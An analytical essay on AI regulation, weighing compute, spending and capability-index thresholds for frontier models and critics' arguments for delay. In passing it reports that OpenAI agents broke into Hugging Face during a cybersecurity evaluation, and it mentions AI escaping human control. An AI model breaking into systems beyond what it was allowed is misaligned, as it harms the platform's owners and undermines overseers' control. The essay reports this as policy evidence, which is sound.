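Developers have had to decide what to do with models whose test results are unclear. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called "High" and a more serious one called "Critical". In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, Reuters reported. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

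A model can therefore count as crossing a threshold because nobody can show that it falls below it. This makes poor measurements much more useful. Suppose a 40-hour horizon is dangerous. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it would not be covered by a rule for models that have probably reached 40 hours, but it would be covered by a rule that applies to every model unless the developer can show that its horizon is shorter.

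The drawback of the second rule is that the less anyone knows about a model, the more likely the rule is to cover it. A university could not afford to prove that each of its small models is safe. Regulators therefore need another criterion to determine first which developers must provide proof, and they can use compute or spending.

OpenAI's precautions also don't show that companies can be left to apply such a rule themselves. OpenAI chose the levels, ran or commissioned the tests and decided how much doubt justified precautions. Another company with the same results could reach a conclusion that suited it better. A law would have to let a regulator make the decision, or at least overrule the developer. The AI Futures Project's proposal to set limits according to a model's assessed risk also raises the question of who assesses that risk.

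### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers and look at everything risky they do, instead of trying to sort models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

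They don't object to proxies as such, which the law uses all the time, but they think the properties of models change too fast to make good ones. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. A developer might also run dozens of such models together, and the combined system could be as dangerous as one large model. Companies and their budgets change more slowly, and legislators without technical training can keep track of them.

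Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that dangerous capabilities should trigger a law directly. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them, and such properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring new duties. This objection is strong against a law that relies on whatever tests companies choose to run, but much weaker if the law requires every company above a spending or compute threshold to run the tests, because those companies would have to look anyway.

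Some AI risks have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret method for training powerful AI, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Regulating companies rather than individual models would cover these risks and avoid disputes about when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it found in its systems.

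Bommasani and colleagues are skeptical of company-level measures and caution against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore how the AI industry works. By headcount, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look like fairly small businesses, while a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI looks like a major developer. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model.

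A threshold for AI spending avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't depend on headcount and counts only the share of the manufacturer's budget that goes to AI. But it would miss a company that caught up with the frontier cheaply, and catching up gets cheaper every year. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years. If total development costs fell as fast, a rival could spend about $28 million to match what a company achieved with $1 billion two years earlier. Total costs probably fall more slowly, since staff don't get cheaper at that rate, but a rival could still spend far less than the threshold.

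Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules. They are less worried about a company splitting its budget between subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, because courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one.

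The sample wording would also exempt a company that builds only biological design tools, however much it spent, because it covers only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Lawyers could argue for years over its reference to abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

Spending is still a good initial filter. It is available now and works better than compute for reasoning models and systems built from many small models. But it misses much the same specialized tools and cheap follower models that compute does, so a legislature that switched from compute to spending would improve its bill, but the main objection to it would remain.

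### Combining several measures in an index

Hooker wants to audit the models that rank highest on a composite index, and Ho and colleagues have built a capability scale that shows such an index is feasible. Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

The threshold in this definition rises as AI improves, so nobody has to keep updating it. If the best score on an index was 140 a year ago and is 155 today, every general-purpose system that scores at least 140 counts as frontier AI. In another year, the threshold will be 155.

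But a model doesn't become harmless because better ones exist. If a model that scores 145 can help someone build a biological weapon, it will be just as dangerous next year, when it is no longer frontier AI. Another problem, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, is that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope. If the best score rose only from 140 to 141, a system would have to score within one point of the best to count.

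A fixed capability score could serve as the threshold, but someone would have to decide which score is dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer. A rise from 140 to 145 on an index may be small, and a rise from 145 to 150 enormous. The index can still rank models, which is enough for a legislature that only wants to audit the best ones, but it can't by itself show where danger begins.

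An average also hides specialized models, such as one that is excellent at designing proteins and bad at everything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with an audit triggered when a model crosses any of them. Regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models that didn't need auditing. Each extra threshold would catch additional harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so the scheme would only work with enough staff to grant exemptions promptly.

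Brundage and colleagues understand why legislators prefer compute, revenue or spending to an index. These proxies are imperfect, but they are often easier to administer and explain, and companies can predict whether they will be covered. An index can't offer that predictability, because nobody knows a model's score before training, and officials must keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

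### Is measurement catching up?

METR has since raised its ceiling. On 20 November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models did worse on the tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful.

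The best models also had higher scores by then. According to The Information's account of the update, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, a 40-hour horizon would grow about 100-fold to 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. METR can't pay people to spend two years on each task to find out how long it takes. Naam's data suggest that real work will lag far behind this projection, but a law based on METR's measure would depend on the measured horizon.

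One method that may do better is METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. Because the method measures how much a model improves something and has no pass mark, it is less likely to run out of hard tasks. But it covers only one project so far, and METR calls its estimate of what people cost very uncertain.

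Evaluators are making progress, but their measurements are falling behind the most capable models. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough for METR to judge the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Seven months later, METR had more long tasks but could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Large errors did little harm while models were far from dangerous, but as models get closer to a threshold, the same errors leave the regulator unsure whether they have crossed it.

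A legislature that waits a year can expect better tests, but also models that are harder to test. It is unlikely to get a single criterion that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A more realistic improvement is to use compute or spending to decide which developers to regulate, test their models, and hold them accountable for whatever the tests leave uncertain. This approach is already available and would probably improve with use, since evaluators would learn most from access to models and internal records that companies can now refuse to share.

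## Why do some critics want regulation to wait?

Critics of early regulation doubt that a flawed law would improve with use. They expect it to mislead the public, go out of date, cover more and more companies, or make a better law harder to pass.

### False security

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system and would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He refused to accept rules that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis",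 roughly a study of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading.

These objections call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, the law should cover more models, perhaps with a second threshold like the one Biden's order set for biology. If how a model is used matters most, the law needs a different criterion. Only the missing study is a reason to wait, and only until it is done. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that when Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced work on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. He also wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

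A partial law can do more harm than no law if people rely on it too much. A hospital might buy a small model without testing it because staff assume the state has checked it, or legislators might drop a bill on biological tools because they think they have dealt with the problem. But this effect would have to be large to outweigh the law's benefits. Suppose that without a law, large models would cause six serious incidents and small models four. If the law prevented half of the incidents from large models, complacency would have to cause more than three extra incidents from small models for the law to do net harm. These numbers are invented, but Newsom gave no evidence of complacency on anything like that scale.

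Newsom was right that systems with little computing power can do serious harm. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud, based on details such as income and dual nationality. It wrongly flagged many poor and minority families. Some had to repay money they didn't owe, some were separated, and some people killed themselves. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, wants regulators to judge AI systems mainly by their use and effects, with compute as one input among several. A law on frontier models would not have helped these families, but it would not have stopped lawmakers from passing another law that did. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before his veto.

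Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doesn't believe Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered too little. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about its "chilling effect", and Mowshowitz thinks a bill that also covered small models would have been even more likely to get a veto. He suspects the real reason was lobbying, fear of harming the industry, or presidential ambitions. He may be right, but the reason Newsom gave could still be a good argument against the bill.

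Mowshowitz also argues against regulating uses of AI instead of models. SB 1047 mainly required companies that spent more than $100 million on a model to publish a safety plan and follow it. Rules on uses would apply to anyone who used AI for a regulated purpose, including the small businesses and academics that SB 1047 didn't cover. They would also do little about the worst dangers, because people can use a capable general model for almost any purpose, and a developer can't take back a model once the public has downloaded it.

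A state may well need both rules on uses, which would have suited the Dutch case, and rules on developers, which suit catastrophic misuse. The veto message is therefore a weak argument for rejecting SB 1047, though a fair one for passing further laws. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that California could have started with the largest models and extended the law later.

### Obsolescence

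Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, thought that any compute threshold would soon be at the wrong level. His *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) compares compute with the size of a bank. Banks generally want to grow even if that brings closer supervision, but AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason. Ball mentions Sakana AI, a Japanese company that used very little compute to merge existing open models into a new one, which did better on tests than the originals.

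Ball thought this left legislators with two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the largest models, the law would cover only the richest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. He saw little value in that because he believed the largest companies already took safety seriously and tested their models thoroughly. If legislators instead left the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the law would eventually cover much of the industry.

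After the veto, Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) discussed reasoning models and a second problem for compute thresholds. Developers were learning to spread one training run over several data centres. SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A customer could try to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP by dividing it between four data centres, each handling only 2.5 × 10^25. Ball concedes that dividing a run this way may never work well. The sites have to keep billions of rapidly changing numbers synchronized, and nobody knew whether training could be split between data centres with different owners.

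Splitting a training run across data centres hides it from them but doesn't reduce the total compute. The finished model is still above the threshold, and a developer who conceals it is breaking the law. Decentralized training therefore has little bearing on where the threshold should be, but it is a reason to give regulators other ways of finding out about these models, such as access to company records and protection for whistleblowers.

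Ball's case against a rising threshold has also become less convincing. A law that covers only the companies with the most compute can still give early warning of dangerous capabilities, and those companies' own precautions have turned out less reliable than he assumed. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before.

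His conclusion was narrower than his titles suggest. He accepted compute thresholds for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting the four largest companies to talk to the government, and he would have allowed reporting requirements for the largest training runs. He opposed a costly, lasting law based on compute and preferred amendments to existing law, voluntary standards and guidance on safety testing.

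Ball has since moved further from the case for waiting. In April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, he wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work, though he still rejected government licensing. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he is now building a team to shape OpenAI's frontier AI policy, which gives him a stake in how AI is regulated.

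### Expanding scope

In September 2026, the economist Robin Hanson argued that regulation of powerful AI would have to keep expanding. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. It would cost $37,000 at the slowest rate and $37 at the fastest.

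As prices fall, more companies and governments can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI, so a regulator who wants to control every system of a given power must monitor more and more systems. Monitoring specialized chips and large data centres might be enough at first, but later the regulator would also have to monitor other hardware. Hanson sees no clear boundary between AI and other software at which this expansion would stop, and he thinks regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope anyway.

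His figures are for the cost of using AI, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training it. For compute thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides a better test of his argument. Kumar and Manning forecast how much computing power the world would have for AI, estimated how much of it developers would use for training, and divided that between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

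| Threshold | April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 models | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 models | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

The forecast supports Hanson's argument as it applies to fixed thresholds, and so do other projections. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But a threshold tied to the largest training run covers about the same number of new models each year. These forecasts are rough, and Kumar and Manning used data from before reasoning models, but the difference between fixed and moving thresholds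 is large.

Hanson thinks a moving threshold might make sense if the only danger is that the most powerful systems escape control, because stronger systems could restrain weaker ones. It makes less sense for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that model stays dangerous after better ones appear. Hanson also notes that the number of regulated developers would grow again if the law severely limited how powerful AI could become, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit while everyone else caught up. An initial filter doesn't cause this problem, because it lets the leaders keep developing more powerful AI.

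For dangers like the pathogen, Hanson is right that regulators would have to cover more and more developers or leave some dangerous models unregulated. But the crude proxy doesn't cause this problem. A perfect test of dangerous capability would expand the law's scope even faster, because it would also catch dangerous models trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. Waiting for such a test would therefore make Hanson's problem worse.

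His argument is against trying to control all AI of a given power, whatever the criterion. He accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control and how much harm it would then do.

In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A spending or revenue test can limit this expansion.

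That is plausible if compute is the only test. But Anthropic based the bill on a framework that also considers company size, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that framework, the rules cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the final bill keeps those conditions, most startups will stay exempt however cheap training becomes.

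Legislators can also let a regulator raise the threshold as the technology changes, but some critics object to that too. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* described an early analysis that condemned the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, because the regulator could move the thresholds. An official who can raise a threshold to exempt small developers may also be able to lower it to include them. Congress could let officials only raise the threshold, but they could not then respond as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to develop.

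### Lock-in

An outdated threshold does more damage the longer it stays in law, and the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, doubt that legislatures correct their mistakes promptly. Once a statute takes effect, companies plan around it, and some people's businesses come to depend on it. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, which led manufacturers across the country to use flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier expect compute thresholds to cover many more models than legislators intended, and they conclude that "doing nothing may be the best option of all".

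There is some evidence that AI thresholds persist in this way. Biden's order is no longer in force, but its placeholder figure of 10^26 FLOP now appears in laws in California, New York and Illinois and in a draft federal bill, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Legislators copy other thresholds too. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would do over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this threshold came directly from California law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not reach it.

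Lawmakers can still change a threshold after it has been copied. New York's law originally covered distilled models and required a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, but the state removed both provisions in March 2026. The legislature made this quick revision to match California's wording. An early law may therefore be easy to amend and still influence what others do.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest some protections in case legislators go ahead anyway. Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as the regulator having enough expertise to enforce it. A law can also require a review of whether it has worked. These measures would deal with much of the lock-in problem, but Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will use them, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision.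 But if politicians are that reluctant to revisit a subject, a legislature that puts off a law until the evidence improves may never return to it.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for waiting on economic grounds in its 2025 comments to the White House science office. A government that waits can still write a more precise rule later, but companies can't recover what they spent complying with a bad one. ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 commercial spaceflight law, which it describes as prohibiting safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Regulators used the time to learn from actual flights, and the industry developed reusable rockets.

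This precedent supports less delay than ICLE suggests. Even before 2023, the aviation regulator licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards to protect the public. Congress mainly postponed rules on spacecraft design, and passengers had to be told of the risks and consent to them. Victims of an epidemic or a cyberattack have not consented to the risk. If AI law followed the same pattern, the government would regulate risks to the public from the start and postpone other rules.

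### Burden and liability

Complying with a law can cost a small company almost as much as a large one. A safety programme that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 20% at one that earns $10 million. ICLE warns that such costs keep smaller competitors out. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, and of harming startups in the process.

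The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. Whether a law burdens small companies depends largely on where it sets those thresholds. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, so the company that earns $10 million would not have to follow them.

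Mowshowitz looked at share prices to see whether investors expected SB 1047 to hurt the industry. On 17 September 2024, the bill's chances of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a prediction market. The share prices of large technology companies did not move noticeably then or on the first trading day after the veto. Investors apparently did not expect the bill to harm Nvidia much, even though the whole industry uses its chips. This is weak evidence about startups, since most are not publicly traded.

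Some critics would rely on lawsuits instead of new rules. Dickinson and Frazier want judges to apply existing law on negligence and defective products, adapting it to new facts case by case. Sacks similarly argued that AI companies already face enormous claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they can slow down whenever they like without the government's permission.

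The threat of a lawsuit is a good incentive for a company to prevent damage it can afford to pay for, but a much weaker one if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Ball, who is skeptical of most AI regulation, made fun of the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough. "I look forward to suing them", he told the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks AI companies have some responsibility to prevent such harms, but he worries that "regulation invites path dependency" when nobody understands the long-term problem well enough to choose a path.

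### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also worry about early AI laws, but they want more legislation. Their term "regulatory debt" is adapted from "technical debt", the software term for shortcuts that make later changes harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government relies on laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing laws that suit a new technology.

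American privacy law is one of their examples. In 1973, a government advisory committee recommended a general code for handling personal data. Congress applied it only to federal agencies, then passed narrow laws for one industry or scandal at a time. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

Ramzanali and Lenhart see recent laws on frontier AI as more patches of this kind. They concede that such laws "may be necessary today", but want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. ICLE, like Dickinson and Frazier, recommends relying on existing law, but by Ramzanali and Lenhart's definition that would add to the debt. The history of privacy law also suggests that a legislature can find early inaction as hard to reverse as an early rule.

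### What the critics want instead

Some of these critics would oppose most new AI rules even if legislators had a perfect threshold. Hanson opposes trying to control powerful AI through strong global regulation, and Dickinson and Frazier prefer the courts, with narrow, temporary statutes as a fallback. Sacks's position is less clear. In September 2026, he thought AI companies didn't need a new approval process, but in October he conceded that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies".

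A larger group sees a poor threshold as a reason to change the law or add to it. The Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Van der Geest wants requirements that depend on how people use AI, and Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency. Ball now favours a light-touch system in which private organizations check companies' safety claims.

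ICLE makes the clearest case for waiting until the evidence improves. It also wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models, so even a state that thought the evidence was already good enough could not act. Newsom belongs partly in this group, because he rejected one bill for lack of a study but insisted that California should regulate before a catastrophe. The sunrise clause is a compromise: the legislature passes the law now and specifies what must happen before it takes effect. The spaceflight law likewise set a date and made an exception for serious incidents, while a promise to regulate AI once there is better evidence includes neither.

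## Is a flawed threshold a reason to hold back oversight?

People who would pass an AI law with a flawed threshold give two reasons. The speed argument is that delay would do more harm than the threshold's errors. The no-reason argument is that every legal line is flawed, so a flaw by itself can't count against a law. Many people use both, but one can fail without the other. If AI progress stopped for ten years, the speed argument would lose most of its strength, while the no-reason argument would be unchanged.

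### The speed argument

Written out, the speed argument looks like this:

1. Any threshold that legislators could use today will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and these errors are costly.
2. Developers may build models that can cause serious harm before anyone finds a much better threshold.
3. In the meantime, a law with today's threshold would prevent more harm than its errors would cause.
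4. Legislators should therefore pass the law now.

Anyone who argues this way agrees with the critics that errors matter. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how soon dangerous models will arrive and how much a law would do about them. A critic could defeat the argument by showing that a much better threshold will be ready next spring, or that developers would ignore the law.

Zvi Mowshowitz warns against delay in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain’t one*, his 2024 reply to a list of claims by the economist Samuel Hammond. Hammond thinks it unwise to write comprehensive statutes while AI is changing so fast that nobody is sure what they would be regulating. Mowshowitz mostly agrees and would keep details out of the law, but he adds that "our government is slow, so we cannot afford to wait too long". If passing a law and staffing a regulator takes three years, a legislature that starts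 when a danger is two years away will be a year late. But a slow government also takes longer to correct an early mistake, which supports the critics who worry about lock-in.

The claim that danger is near has become easier to defend since OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. That supports the second premise but not the third, because OpenAI took its precautions without a law requiring them. Someone making the speed argument still has to say what a law would add, such as a regulator who could overrule the developer.

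Legislators may also be unable to find out how urgent the matter is without some oversight. Hammond thinks people who doubt that highly capable AI is near can still favour making developers disclose what they are building, since this leaves the government more options under uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that a government can't be confident that such AI is not near if it can't see what the leading companies are doing. A critic who wants to wait for evidence of danger therefore needs to explain where the evidence will come from. This argument only justifies reporting and testing, though, because a legislature can find out what companies have built without banning anything.

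### The no-reason argument

The no-reason argument makes no claim about urgency:

1. Every legal threshold covers some cases that it shouldn't and misses some that it should cover.
2. Legislators are right to use thresholds anyway, so this kind of error is not in itself a reason to go without a law.
3. A compute threshold makes this kind of error.
4. The mere fact that it does so is therefore no reason to go without a law on advanced AI.

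Arnold and Bernardo (2025), who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, commented on the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They call thresholds "easy targets for criticism" because they are somewhat arbitrary, just as it is somewhat arbitrary to set a speed limit at 65 miles per hour and not 66. They write that the same is true in every other area of policy, and "government goes on nonetheless".

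The comparison to speed limits is a good answer to people who complain that nobody can justify 10^26 FLOP over a slightly different number, but a weaker answer to those who object to measuring compute at all. Speed is closely connected to danger, because a crash at 80 miles per hour is much worse than one at 40. A compute threshold is more like a limit on engine size. Cars with large engines can go faster, but many of their owners drive carefully, and small cars can also be in fatal crashes.

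Besides making the speed limit comparison, Arnold and Bernardo want legislators to check how closely a proxy follows the risk, how easily companies could evade it, whether companies can tell if it covers them, and whether it will stay accurate. They think compute does well on the first three. They argue that even though models can now improve their answers by using more inference, if two models use the same amount, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. That is plausible for models built with similar methods, but it didn't hold for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, whose methods differed. They concede that compute adapts less easily to change than direct measures of capability or risk, and recommend combining it with capability evaluations.

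In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, the list that Mowshowitz was answering, Hammond calls training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy for model capability" and praises its simplicity. He would use it temporarily to choose which companies must run safety tests and make disclosures. He thinks these duties are no real barrier to entry for a company that can afford a training run of more than $100 million. Tests costing $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million run, but about 14% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $7 million. His point therefore becomes weaker as the threshold or the price of computing falls.

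Hammond's defence therefore depends on the duties being light and the measure being temporary. The second condition has only partly held, since the executive order he was defending is gone but state laws still use its 10^26 figure.

### Comparing a threshold with real alternatives

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds against the alternative of measuring danger directly. Under that alternative, every new model would need slow, expensive evaluations. These would catch some dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, but most would be run on models that nobody had reason to fear, and many startups couldn't afford them. The article instead proposes testing the models trained with the most compute and restricting only those that turn out to be dangerous.

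Parts of the article are out of date. It suggests a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected GPT-5 to need. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold based on those expectations could have missed it. The article allows for this kind of change by proposing to also count later training and perhaps inference. It sets aside what to do once smaller models catch up, so it defends compute only as a way to notice a dangerous capability when it first appears.

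The economist Harold Demsetz gave a general form of this reasoning in 1969. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his complaint that economists compared existing institutions with an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the institutions were inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and thought they should instead compare the real options and choose the one that would probably come closest to the ideal.

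Demsetz named three mistakes in comparing something real with something ideal. One is to assume that the alternative is better. Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrates it in her speech *Alligators in Nirvana* with a story about an opera competition. The judge hears the first singer make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her. A legislature does much the same if it rejects a compute threshold for its errors and trusts that a later criterion will have fewer.

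People also forget that removing a flaw takes resources, a mistake Demsetz called the fallacy of the free lunch. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) recounts his example of iron ore. Mining companies leave some ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Similarly, a threshold that misses a few dangerous models may be the best one available if regulators could find those models only by testing thousands of harmless ones.

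The third mistake is to assume that people will behave differently from how they do. A law makes this mistake if it relies on companies to volunteer that their own models are dangerous. A plan to wait also makes it if it relies on politicians to return to the subject as soon as the evidence improves, even if other issues occupy them by then.

Demsetz's criticism also applies to supporters of regulation. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, another economist, who had argued that free markets would invest too little in invention and that the government or a similar body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had found a fault in the market without properly examining how well the government would do. Peirce likewise used Demsetz to urge caution about regulation, since officials have interests of their own and agencies rarely work as designed. Someone who wants an AI law therefore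 has to show both that unregulated AI is dangerous and that the regulator would have enough staff, skill and access to reduce the danger.

Having no law also produces errors, because it is equivalent to a threshold set so high that no model ever reaches it. Among the ten hypothetical models in the first section, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misclassifies four. It misses two dangerous models, B and D, and requires unnecessary examinations of two harmless ones, F and G. Having no law misclassifies five, only one more, but all five are dangerous models (B, D, H, I and J) that nobody has to examine.

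### When errors are too large

The no-reason argument refutes the claim that there should be no law because a threshold is imperfect, but not the claim that a particular threshold's errors are too large. To see the difference, suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of which are dangerous, and an examination costs $1 million and always detects the danger.

| Option | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Total cost | Cost per dangerous model found |
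| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | 0 | 0 | $0 | Not applicable |
| Threshold X | 20 | 6 | $20 million | $3.3 million |
| Threshold Y | 300 | 3 | $300 million | $100 million |
| Examine every model | 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion | $100 million |

Both X and Y are over- and under-inclusive, so the argument that a flawed threshold is no reason to hold back oversight defends them equally well. But X is a useful filter, while Y is no better than chance, since 300 of the models picked at random would also include three dangerous ones on average. A critic therefore has a good reason to reject Y without demanding perfection.

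Even Y could be better than no law if each dangerous model would otherwise do more than $100 million of damage and the examination led someone to prevent that damage. The legislature should still choose X, which finds twice as many dangerous models for a fifteenth of the cost. If nobody has thought of X yet, the case for waiting depends on whether anyone is likely to.

The two kinds of error also count differently when we compare a flawed law with no law. If a threshold misses a dangerous model, the public is usually no worse off than with no law, because nobody would have had to examine the model then either. The exceptions are side effects, such as complacency about uncovered models or developers switching to a dangerous design because the law doesn't cover it. Apart from these, only the burden on covered models can make the law worse than nothing. Missed models matter much more when we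 compare the law with a better one that might come later, since the better law could have caught them.

This makes it hard to show that an initial filter does more harm than good. Used as a filter, X wastes $14 million a year on testing harmless models. If X were a cap, users would lose the full value of those 14 models. The same threshold's errors may therefore be too large for a ban but acceptable for a testing requirement.

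Compute thresholds produce both false positives and false negatives. In his reply to Hammond, Mowshowitz acknowledged only the false positives, in which someone trains a model badly with a lot of compute and gets a weak model. If those were the only errors, critics would have little to complain about except the cost of some unnecessary tests. But thresholds also miss capable models that used less compute, such as distilled models and biological tools.

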